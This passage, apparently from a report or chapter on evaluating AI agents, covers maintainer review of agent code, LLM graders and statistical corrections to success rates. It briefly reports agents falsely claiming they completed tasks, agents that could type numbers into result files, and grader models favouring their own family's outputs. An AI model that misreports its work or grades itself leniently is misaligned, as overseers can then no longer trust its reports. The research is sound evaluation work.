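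The rise reflects both better models and improvements the Center for AI Safety made to the agents' setup. The agents had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent reviewed each product as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

People still did the grading. The Center for AI Safety had built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older agents, but it then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.25%. GPT-5.5's work on a bathroom redesign shows how a judge can go wrong. The brief asked for images of the new design, and the agent supplied a convincing picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A reviewer had to open the model in the right program to see this.

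Scores have continued to rise. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, cites comparisons Anthropic published in November that put Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, Opus 5.5 at about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at about 20.8%. Comparing these with July's scores requires knowing who did the grading, since the automated judge more than doubled the scores of both newer models it graded. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, caution that even high scores on this benchmark would not mean agents can do whole jobs.

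### Code that passed the tests but not the review

Unit tests and human reviewers can grade the same programming work, so researchers can measure what the tests miss. METR's August 2025 study used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the human developers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the original developers' tests, and it passed those tests in 38% of trials, plus or minus 19 points.

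METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions for five kinds of defect. They counted a submission as mergeable, meaning that the project could adopt it without substantial further work, only if it had none of them. No submission met that standard, and every one had at least three of the defects:

| Defect | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
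| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Important parts have no adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, passing the tests made little difference. This is plausible because the tests checked what the code did, not whether it was documented. But only four of the reviewed submissions had passed. Even if half of all passing submissions were mergeable, there would be a one-in-sixteen chance that a sample of four contained none.

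An unmergeable submission could still be useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair one that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. These estimates are rough and come from METR's staff rather than the projects' developers. Both projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and testing, so other projects might accept the same code.

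The March 2026 study was larger and had real maintainers review the patches. They reviewed 296 agent-written patches for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, drawn from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. For each patch, a maintainer accepted it or requested changes, and gave the main reason for any rejection.

METR made the review easier by asking the maintainers not to mark patches down for missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. In the August study, all four submissions that passed the tests were missing tests of their own. The tasks were also smaller, with human solutions changing about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in August.

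To measure how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68% of these. Their objections seem to have been mostly minor, as they rated the human patches on average 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR then divided each agent's acceptance rate by this baseline:

adjusted rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

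If the maintainers accepted an agent's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is therefore 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

On average, the maintainers' acceptance rates were 34.9 percentage points lower than the test scores before this adjustment and 24.2 points lower after it. These gaps imply that the average agent passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that the maintainers accepted its work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR's summary is that roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were unfit to merge.

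The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. METR's margin of error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 patches and could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. That range alone would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could reflect either the project's standards or that reviewer's. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones.

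Another assumption could make the gap look too large. In the main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. It checked this with 31 such patches covering 27 tasks, and found one task where a maintainer would have accepted a patch that failed. The sample wasn't random, and it was small enough that the true share of such tasks could be as high as 19%. Finding only one is compatible with the many unfair tests in OpenAI's audit, because a maintainer may reject a patch for its style even if it failed the tests unfairly. Correcting for the one case hardly changed METR's results.

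Maintainers rejected patches for reasons ranging from poor style to code that broke something else or didn't fix the bug. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in their main function. In later Claude models, more of the remaining problems concerned code quality, and GPT-5 was considerably weaker in that area. METR found that the maintainers' acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but it considers this weak evidence because the result depends on which models it includes.

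METR cautions that the study doesn't show a basic limit on what the agents can do. The agents had one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise the patch after reading the maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality and style problems. The Center for AI Safety's results support this, since adding a second agent to criticise the work improved performance on the Remote Labor Index. A company whose developers review every patch and send it back with comments could therefore get more acceptable patches from these agents than the maintainers' acceptance rates suggest. If it instead merges whatever passes the tests, the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate is a rough guide to how much substandard code it will let in.

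The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR notes that later models might do better. But later models' results on the same tasks would be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that leading models sometimes remember original fixes, and a model that did so could submit work that the project had already accepted.

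## Grading with language models

Expert review is too slow for many evaluations. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) had agents reproduce the results of machine-learning papers from scratch, and an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. The paper's model grader does it for about $66. Whether that is good value depends on how often the model's grades match an expert's.

### What a model grader receives and returns

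Model graders come in several designs:

| Design | What the grader receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | The task, the agent's product or transcript, and a list of criteria | Pass or fail, or a number of points, for each criterion |
| Comparison with a reference | The task, the agent's answer and a known correct answer | Whether the two answers agree |
| Preference | The task and two unlabelled products | The better product, or a tie |
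| Panel | Any of the above, sent to several models | A majority verdict or an average score |
| Agent as grader | The task, the criteria, and a computer with the product on it | A verdict reached after opening files or running the work |

A language model that compares an answer with a reference can accept a correct answer that a text match would reject for its wording, but the task must have a known answer. For open-ended work, a model can instead choose the better of two outputs. The order of the outputs may influence its choice, so it is worth running each comparison a second time with the order reversed. A panel of models, like a panel of human graders, helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes.

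A grading agent can find faults that don't show in a transcript, such as the misshapen 3D model behind GPT-5.5's convincing picture of a bathroom. PaperBench gets part of this benefit with fewer resources. A program runs the tested agent's code on a fresh machine, and a model grader then reads the logs and results. This makes it easier to tell real results from numbers the tested agent typed into a file.

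### Rewriting a vague criterion

Suppose a bakery chain asks a research agent whether to replace its delivery vans with electric ones, and the rubric says "The report is well researched." One grader might reward a long list of sources, while another might object that half of them are advertisements. For research reports, Anthropic suggests checking whether the sources support the claims, whether the report covers the key facts, and whether the sources are authoritative. For the vans, that could become:

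| Check | What the grader needs |
|---|---|
| The report gives prices for at least two electric vans | The report |
| Each price appears in the source cited for it | The report and saved copies of its sources |
| Each claim about range comes from an independent test, not from the van's maker | The report and saved copies of its sources |
| The report compares each van's winter range with the chain's longest route | The report and the client's brief |
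| The cost comparison assumes the same mileage and number of years for electric and diesel vans | The report |

Anthropic recommends giving each criterion its own grader instead of using one grader for everything, which makes a polished introduction less likely to raise the score for the prices. Anthropic also advises letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. If a cited page has disappeared and nobody saved a copy, the grader can't check the price, and it will guess if it has to choose between pass and fail. A person can settle the unknown cases, or the evaluator can report how many there were. If one criterion produces many unknowns, the grader probably isn't getting the evidence it needs.

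PaperBench uses a detailed version of this approach. Starace and colleagues wrote each rubric with one of the original paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. A rubric is a tree that divides the work into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 papers have 8,316 of these smallest requirements, or about 416 each. The model grades each one as pass or fail, and weighted averages at each level of the tree combine the results into a single score. Because a submission is often too long for the model to read in full, the model ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten, so it could fail a requirement that the agent met in a lower-ranked file.

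### GDPval's experts and their automated stand-in

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, used both experts and a model grader on the same work, so their grades can be compared directly. Experts in the relevant occupation saw the request, its files and two or more unlabelled products, ranked the products and explained their choice in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each AI model produced three products for each of the 220 published tasks, and three experts graded each product. Grading one model therefore took nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total, or about a year of full-time work.

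Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names but left the contents unchanged. Some experts may still have guessed which model they were grading, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

OpenAI then trained a grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. It receives the request, the files, two products and a rubric, and picks the better product. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, an expert trained in writing rubrics drafted each one and a professional from the task's occupation reviewed it. A model then helped refine the rubric, and an expert checked every revision.

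To measure agreement, they scored each verdict 1 if it favoured the AI's product, 0 if it favoured the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For an expert's score H and the grader's score A,

agreement = 1 − |H − A|

averaged over all the products. The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. These are the figures of 66% and 71% that OpenAI usually quotes. A coin toss would get 50% on this measure, so neither figure is high. When other experts looked again at products with which GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings put GPT-5's product ahead.

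The grader is not interchangeable with another expert, even though its agreement rate is only five points lower. Experts have different tastes and miss different things, so their errors partly cancel out when several of them grade each model's work. A single automated grader that favours long reports will favour them in every comparison, and running it more often won't help. Suppose experts prefer an agent's product half the time. Leaving ties aside, a grader that disagrees with them in 34% of comparisons could give the agent a win rate anywhere from 16% to 84%, depending on how many of its disagreements favour the agent. The agreement rate doesn't show this because it is calculated from absolute differences.

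The average also conceals differences between models. The grader agreed less with experts on the work of OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models favour their own output. That is plausible, but lower agreement alone doesn't prove favouritism, again because the measure doesn't show which side the grader favoured when it disagreed with the experts. Comparing the win rates that the grader and the experts gave each model would settle the question. Until that is done, the grader is a poor choice for comparing OpenAI's models with competitors' models.

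Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. In a 2026 poster, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the top model matched or beat the professional in about 74% of comparisons, up from 47.6% in the original study. The 2025 agreement figures for both the grader and the experts may therefore be too high for current models.

The grader also can't assess some tasks, so OpenAI marks 12 of the 220 as ungradable and leaves them out of the agreement figures. The grader has no internet access, so it can't judge a task such as finding music online. It can run only Python, which rules out three software tasks. Missing fonts can make a good document look wrong, and the grader handles sounds other than speech poorly. OpenAI still recommends human experts and does not consider the grader a full substitute for them. The grader is better suited to quick checks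 during development, with experts confirming any important result.

### Tests on agents' transcripts

A grader's false passes lower its *precision*, the share of the trials it passes that actually succeeded. Its false fails lower its *recall*, the share of successful trials that it passes.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured both for 12 model graders on 1,302 trials from five benchmarks of web tasks. Six researchers who work on web agents labelled the trials. On a subset that two people labelled, they agreed 89.3% of the time. The most precise grader used GPT-4o and saw the agent's actions and reasoning along with a text description of the final page. Its recall was 83.1% and its precision 69.8%, so about three in ten of the trials it passed had failed. The benchmarks' own code checks had a higher precision, 83.8%, but a recall of only 55.9%, so they rejected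 about 44% of the successful trials.

Precision and recall together determine how far a grader distorts the success rate:

reported success rate / true success rate = recall / precision

This ratio is 1.19 for the GPT-4o grader, which overstated success by about a fifth, and 0.67 for the code checks, which understated it by a third.

The graders also had to flag unnecessary actions by the agent that could cause side effects. In tests with GPT-4o mini, only about 7% of these warnings were correct, whatever page information the grader received. A shop could not rely on such a grader to check whether its agent had changed the wrong order.

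Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built a more elaborate grader called WebJudge, along with Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. In WebJudge, a model first lists the key requirements of the task. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps the relevant ones. Finally, it gives a verdict based on the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions. Selecting screenshots lets the model see more than the last one without being overloaded by a hundred of them.

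At least two people labelled each trial, and a third settled any disagreement. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with the human labels 85.7% of the time. Precision and recall follow from the published success rates. If the grader disagrees with people on a share d of trials, and it reports a success rate of j where people report h, then

false passes = (d + j − h) / 2

as a share of all trials. Applied to the six agents in the study, this gives an overall precision of about 85% and a recall of about 77%.

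Xue and colleagues also ran WebJudge on the AgentRewardBench trials. There the o4-mini version had a precision of 82.0%, much higher than the earlier graders, but it rejected many good trials. These are the success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks:

| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o grader | WebJudge with o4-mini | Code checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
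| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 32.1% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 14.5% | 18.4% |

WebJudge was far too strict but put the four agents in the right order. The GPT-4o grader and the code checks both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, contrary to the experts. A developer choosing between agents might prefer WebJudge, but all three methods would need a correction to give an accurate success rate.

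Starace and colleagues tested PaperBench's grader against experts' verdicts on individual requirements. With OpenAI's o1, precision and recall were both 84%. The cheaper o3-mini, which they chose for the benchmark, had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.83. They calculated each figure separately for passes and fails and averaged the two, so random guessing has an F1 of about 0.49, and the results aren't directly comparable with AgentRewardBench's. GPT-4o cost more than o3-mini, at $120 per submission, but had an F1 of only 0.73.

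Several graders from 2026 have better reported results. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) presents the Universal Verifier, which agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other. It passed almost none of the failed trials, while WebJudge passed at least 22% of them and the grader from an older benchmark, WebVoyager, at least 45%. Giving the older graders the same model as the Universal Verifier helped only modestly, so most of the improvement came from its design. On Xue and colleagues' own trials, though, WebJudge with o4-mini passed only about 9% of the failures, so a grader's error rate on one set of trials may not hold on another.

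*WebRetriever* (2026) adds fixed rules and a log of the browser's requests to the website, which can show whether the agent applied a search filter. Its grader agreed with people on 97.0% of trials by three of the Online-Mind2Web agents, compared with 87.0% for WebJudge with o4-mini. It also used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may account for part of the gain.

In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, a model grader that checked individual criteria agreed with human labels on 95.7% of the criteria and 97.0% of whole tasks. Only one person labelled each of the 100 trials, so these figures can't be compared with how often people agree with each other. A simpler setup in *StructAgent* (2026), which used WebJudge's method with the small open model Qwen3.5-27B, did worse, matching human labels in 129 of 150 trials. Its 7 false passes partly offset its 14 false fails, so the measured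 success rate was only 4.7 points too low, although 14% of the verdicts were wrong.

### Taking the agent's word for it

Many false passes happen because the grader accepts the agent's own account. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The grader repeated the claim and passed the trial. In another, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but described it as the right one, and the grader agreed. Advani found that nearly half of failed retail trials in τ-bench ended with an unfounded claim, so a grader with this weakness would pass many of those trials.

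WebVoyager's grader reads the agent's final answer, and Xue and colleagues found that invented claims in those answers were a main cause of its false passes. WebJudge therefore ignores the final answer and relies on the screenshots and actions. With both graders using GPT-4o, WebJudge agreed with people 83.6% of the time, compared with 73.9% for WebVoyager's grader. The two designs differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to ignoring the final answer.

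Adding evidence may not be enough if the grader can still see the agent's account. When Lù and colleagues gave a GPT-4o mini grader the final screenshot as well as the agent's actions and reasoning, its precision rose only from 60.7% to 64.5%. If the task is to issue a refund, the designer can give the grader the changes to the database and withhold the agent's closing message. If the task is to write a research report, the agent's text is the thing being graded, so the grader has to see it and check each claim against the saved sources.

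### Favouring related models

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether clear criteria prevent a model from favouring its own work. The study used criteria that a program could also verify, so the correct verdicts were known. When an answer failed a criterion, some graders were over 50% more likely to pass it if it was their own. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

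Several obvious remedies for graders' bias towards their own answers have little effect. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that graders favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the bias. Telling the graders which model had written each answer reduced it by only about 8%, so hiding the names can't help much. A panel of models does better, though in the rubric study it reduced the bias without eliminating it.

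Both studies graded written answers. Xue and colleagues expect less bias with web agents, because the grader mostly looks at screenshots of websites rather than model-written text. The evidence from agents is limited but doesn't contradict them. In 32 trials by GPT-5.4 Mini on *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents, a Gemini grader agreed with people slightly better than a grader from the agent's own model family did.

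The safest choice is a grader from a different model family than any of the agents being compared. If the comparison includes every major developer, no such grader may exist. Assigning each agent a grader from another family would mean that some agents face stricter graders than others. It is fairer to use the same panel of graders for every agent and have people grade a sample of each agent's trials.

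### Wording, leniency and strictness

Anthropic warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent verdicts, though this advice comes from practice rather than an experiment. In a related result from the study of rubric-based grading, graders favoured their own work most on negative criteria, which describe something the answer should not contain.

A designer can measure how much a criterion's wording affects the verdicts by writing it in two ways, running both versions on the same trials and counting the verdicts that change. Some will change by chance, so the designer should also run one version twice. Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge three times with the same wording, and the agents' success rates varied by a standard deviation of 1.1 points on average. If rewording the criterion changes many more verdicts than rerunning it does, the criterion needs to be more specific.

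Lenient grading inflates scores most when the agent is weak, because nearly all the trials are failures that the grader could wrongly pass. The automated grader nearly tripled GPT-5.5's score on the Remote Labor Index, and it could have done this by accepting every good product and only about one in eight bad ones.

Making a grader stricter can cause it to fail successful trials, as WebJudge's results on WebArena show. Using a newer or larger model does not guarantee better grading either. In iOSWorld, larger graders agreed with people no better than smaller ones on 128 trials, and GPT-5.4 wrongly failed 27 of them, roughly half of the successful trials judging by the human pass rates. Evaluators should therefore choose a grader based on how often it wrongly passes and wrongly fails trials that people have also graded.

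### Building the human reference

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) is a good model for such a check. Three experts each labelled the same 100 trials, 20 from each of five agents, without seeing the grader's verdicts. They had the same information as the grader, including the changes to the database. If they had seen more, a disagreement might have come from what the grader couldn't see and not from its judgement.

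Having people review only the errors that a model grader flags saves time and shows how many of those errors are real, but it can't reveal the errors that the grader missed. *Counsel* (2026) uses this method to check the errors flagged in agents' transcripts.

A designer should not expect a grader to agree perfectly with human labels, because people disagree with each other. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four people labelled each trial and agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. A grader that matches one person's labels more often than this may have learned that person's habits, or the trials may have been easy.

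The sample also needs enough successes and failures. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, 100 random trials will contain about five successes, too few to estimate recall. Adding successful trials from a better agent helps, but the measured precision then applies only to that mix of trials. A grader that passes 80% of successes and 20% of failures has a precision of 80% when half the trials succeed, but only 31% when one in ten does. The evaluator should therefore report the share of successful trials and the share of failed trials that the grader passes, and repeat the check when the agent or the grader's model changes.

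## Turning grades into a success rate

An evaluator often has grades for the same agent from code that checked every trial, a model that read many of them, and people who looked at a few. Evaluators can combine these grades into one success rate in two main ways. In a *cascade*, each grader settles the trials it can and passes the rest to a slower, more expensive grader. In an *audit*, an automated grader scores every trial, people grade a random sample, and the evaluator uses the difference between the human and automated grades on that sample to correct the automated rate.

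### A cascade of graders

*Grading the Grader* (Zheng and Hsu, 2026) tested a cascade on 153 data-analysis tasks, each with a single number as its answer. The agent, LAMBDA, writes and runs code and comments on the results, so its output can contain dozens of other numbers.

The cascade starts with code. It finds the part of the output that shares the most words with the question, extracts the numbers there, and passes the trial if the closest one is within 2% of the expected answer. Trials that fail go to a model grader, GPT-4o mini, which reads the whole output, picks out the number the agent presents as its answer, and allows a margin of 3%. A person then inspects the results.

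In one task, the agent had to find what share of loans went to people who had a mortgage or owned their home. It printed the right answer, 0.61, and then the first rows of a table with 55 columns. The grading code picked out the number 2, which came from the agent's own instruction to round to two decimal places, and marked the trial as failed. The model grader found the 0.61 and marked the trial as correct.

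| Stage of the cascade | Trials passed so far (of 153) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 62 | 40.5% |
| Model grader | 70 | 45.8% |
| Person | 72 | 47.1% |

Neither automated grader passed any of the 81 trials that the person judged to be failures, so the person could have read only the 83 trials that the automated graders rejected and reached the same total. Zheng and Hsu know there were no false passes because the person read all 153 transcripts.

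These results are very good, but they come from only 72 successes and 81 failures. The model grader recognized 70 of the successes, a recall of 97%, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 99%. It passed none of the failures, which is compatible with a true false-pass rate of up to about 3.7%. A rate that high would matter little for LAMBDA, but it would raise the score of an agent that succeeds 5% of the time to about 8%. The only human grader could also see the automated grades, and single-number answers are much easier to grade than reports or conversations.

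To save time, the person first looked at snippets of up to 100 characters from each output. Judged against the verdict from the full transcript, the person's first impressions from these snippets were wrong in 17 of the 153 cases, while the two automated graders together were wrong in only two. A cascade that ended with the snippets could therefore have made the grades worse. The final grader in a cascade needs to see enough of the transcript to be more accurate than the previous grader.

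This kind of cascade has another weakness, because only rejected trials move on. Later graders can rescue a good trial but never catch a false pass. If two graders make independent mistakes and wrongly pass shares f₁ and f₂ of the failed trials, together they wrongly pass

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

With 4% each, this comes to 7.8%. A cascade therefore suits early graders that almost never pass bad work. People have to check some of the passes as well to find out how often these graders pass bad work.

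### Correcting the rate with an audit

An audit can use a grader that makes many mistakes, as long as people measure them. One method corrects the rate using the grader's *sensitivity*, which is another name for recall, and its *specificity*, the share of failed trials that it correctly fails. If θ is the true success rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity, the grader will pass a share of trials

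p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The first term is the successes it accepts, and the second is its false passes. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders. METR adjusts for strict reviewers by dividing their acceptance rate by 0.68, which is the same formula with a specificity of 1.

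*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) skips the error rates and subtracts the average error directly:

θ = p − (g − h)

Here g is the share of the sample that the grader passes, and h is the share that people pass. The version with a tuned weight, known as PPI++, is

θ = h + λ(p − g)

The estimate starts from the human grades and moves up if the sample seems unusually hard, or down if it seems unusually easy. *PPI++* (2023) multiplies this adjustment by a weight λ. A weight of 1 gives plain prediction-powered inference (PPI), and a weight of 0 ignores the automated grader.

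Suppose a model grader passes 62% of 1,000 trials. The evaluator draws a separate random sample of 100 trials and has both the grader and people grade them:

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 45 | 17 | 62 |
| Grader fails | 3 | 35 | 38 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

In the sample, the grader's pass rate is 14 points higher than the human pass rate, so plain PPI gives 62% − 14% = 48%. For the Rogan–Gladen formula, the grader's sensitivity is 45/48, or 93.8%, and its specificity is 35/52, or 67.3%. The formula gives (0.62 + 0.673 − 1) / (0.673 + 0.938 − 1), also 48%. The methods agree exactly only because the grader happened to pass 62% of both the sample and the rest. If it had passed 66 of the 100 in the sample, the sample would look slightly easier than the rest, and a tuned weight of about 0.6 would lower the human rate by roughly 2.4 points.

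### How many human grades a grader saves

The methods differ in their standard errors, which show how far a result typically falls from the truth by chance. For plain PPI, with n trials that only the grader scored and m that people also graded, the formula is

SE² = p(1 − p)/n + v/m

where v is the variance of the difference between the two verdicts. In this case v is 0.20 − 0.14², because the verdicts differ on 20% of trials and the average difference is 0.14. The two terms are then 0.00024 and 0.00180, and the standard error is 4.5 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) splits the variance in this way, which shows where more effort would help. Here, 88% of it comes from the 100 human grades, so running thousands more automated trials would hardly help.

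The best weight also follows from the table. In the form that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive, it is

λ = n/(n + m) × (a − b)

where a is the share of the grader's passes that people also pass (45/62) and b is the share of its fails that people pass (3/38). Here λ is 0.59. A grader whose passes are no more likely to be successes than its fails would get a weight of 0.

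| Method | Success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, uncorrected | 62% | 1.5 points |
| Human grades alone | 48% | 5.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 48% | 6.7 points |
| Plain PPI | 48% | 4.5 points |
| PPI with the tuned weight | 48% | 4.0 points |

The uncorrected rate has by far the smallest standard error, but it is about 14 points too high. The standard error doesn't include the grader's bias, so more trials would shrink it without correcting the estimate.

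The tuned result is slightly better than using human grades alone. Reaching a standard error of 4.0 points without the automated grader would take 156 human grades, so the 1,100 automated grades replaced 56 human ones. Even with unlimited automated grades, the standard error would fall only to 3.9 points. A grader that correctly identified 95% of successes and 95% of failures would be much more useful. With the same 100 human grades, it would reduce the standard error to about 2.6 points, which would take 379 human grades without a grader.

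Published tests on real data also suggest that mediocre graders save little work. Lee and colleagues compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with human grades alone. Their formula implies that, even with unlimited automated grades and half of the answers right, the correction has the lower variance only if the grader correctly judges at least 85% of the right answers and at least 85% of the wrong ones. None of the seven models they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, but even a small model was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

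Chen and colleagues used newer Arena votes and treated a random 10% of them as the human sample. The 90% confidence intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with plain PPI and 27 to 30 with the tuned weight. These graders were so close to guessing that adding their grades did not narrow the intervals. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes in each sample would have given intervals of 23 to 26 points on their own.

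Plain PPI can also do much worse than human grades alone when the agent is weak. If the grader in the worked case kept its error rates but the agent succeeded in only 5% of trials, human grades alone would have a standard error of 2.2 points. Plain PPI would have a standard error of 4.9 points, because it adds noise from many false passes. Tuning the weight would reduce this to 2.1 points, so it is normally the better choice when using PPI.

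### Which trials people should grade

If people check only the trials that the grader passed, they miss any successes that it rejected. In the worked case, they would find that 17 of the 62 passes were wrong and correct the rate to 45%. The true rate in the sample is 48%, because three of the rejected trials were successes. The error would be much larger with a strict grader such as the code checks in AgentRewardBench. Those checks already gave a success rate that was too low, and checking only the passes would have lowered it further.

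People don't have to grade passes and fails in equal proportion, however. If they grade a random sample of each, the corrected rate is

θ = p × a + (1 − p) × b

with a and b as before. In the worked case this is 0.62 × 45/62 + 0.38 × 3/38, or 48% again. This is useful when successes are rare, because people can grade most of the passes and a smaller share of the fails. The evaluator must not pool the two samples and treat them as a single random one.

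The correction for one agent may be wrong for another. If a new agent succeeds in 90% of trials and the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the grader will pass about 88% of the agent's trials. Subtracting the old correction of 14 points would give 74%, far below the true rate. The old correction is too large because a better agent fails less often, so the grader has fewer failures to pass by mistake.

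Rogan–Gladen would still give 90% here. Lee and colleagues prefer it partly because it works even when the success rate changes, as long as the grader's error rates stay constant. But the error rates often change too. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology exam questions, using a third model as grader. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. When the correction used one set of error rates for both models, it put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded a tie.

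The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. A common measure of a grader's quality is

J = q₀ + q₁ − 1

which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Because Rogan–Gladen divides by J, small errors became huge. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Tuned PPI with separate human grades got the direction right and put Gemma 15 points ahead, which was still too much.

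This test used exam answers, and Fiedler chose biology as an example of severe failure. Agents' transcripts vary even more in length and style than exam answers do, so there is no reason to expect graders' error rates to be more stable on transcripts. The Remote Labor Index's automated judge, tuned on older agents, greatly overstated GPT-5.5's score. An evaluator who tests a new agent should therefore draw a new human-graded sample and report J with its uncertainty for each agent. If J is close to 0, it is better to ignore the automated grader and use the human grades.

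### Repeated trials

When evaluators run each task several times, they can summarise the results with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

If an agent has run a task n times and succeeded c times, the usual estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The fraction in pass@k is the share of those choices that contain only failures, and the fraction in pass^k is the share that contain only successes. The evaluator calculates the estimate for each task and averages over the tasks. With 8 trials and 6 successes, for example, pass^3 is 20/56, or 36%, and pass@3 is 100%, because any three trials must include a success.

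Raising the observed success rate to the power of k is simpler but overestimates pass^k on average. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on a task and the evaluator runs it twice. The true pass^2 is 25%. The observed rate will be 0% a quarter of the time, 50% half the time and 100% a quarter of the time, and squaring these rates gives an average of 37.5%. The formula above gives 0%, 0% and 100% in the three cases, which averages 25%.

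Two agents with the same average can have very different results:

| | Agent A: 75% on every task | Agent B: always passes three-quarters of the tasks, never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 75% | 75% |
| pass@3 | 98% | 75% |
| pass^3 | 42% | 75% |

One trial per task isn't enough to distinguish these agents, but the difference matters a great deal in use. A company that knows which tasks Agent B can't do can give those to its staff and rely on the agent for the rest, whereas Agent A might fail at any task. But Agent A is better for a programmer who can run three attempts and keep one that works. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that serve customers, who expect the same result every time.

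Pass@k is meaningful only if somebody can recognise the successful attempt. Pass^k measures the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, which is different from the chance that it will serve the next k customers well. Agent B's 75% applies only when the same task comes up three times. If three customers bring different, randomly chosen tasks, both agents have a 42% chance of satisfying all three.

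Grading errors also have a larger effect on these measures. If the model grader from the worked case makes independent mistakes in different trials, an agent that never succeeds would get a pass@3 of about 70%, because the grader would wrongly pass at least one of its three attempts on about 70% of tasks. An agent that always succeeds would get a pass^3 of only 82%. Correcting the average success rate doesn't fix either figure. The evaluator can instead have people grade every trial of each task in a random sample.

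### Counting tasks as well as trials

A thousand trials may come from a thousand tasks or from 100 tasks run ten times each. In the second case, the trials of one task tend to succeed or fail together, so they contain less information than a thousand separate tasks. A simple way to allow for this is to calculate the success rate of each task and then use

SE = s / √T

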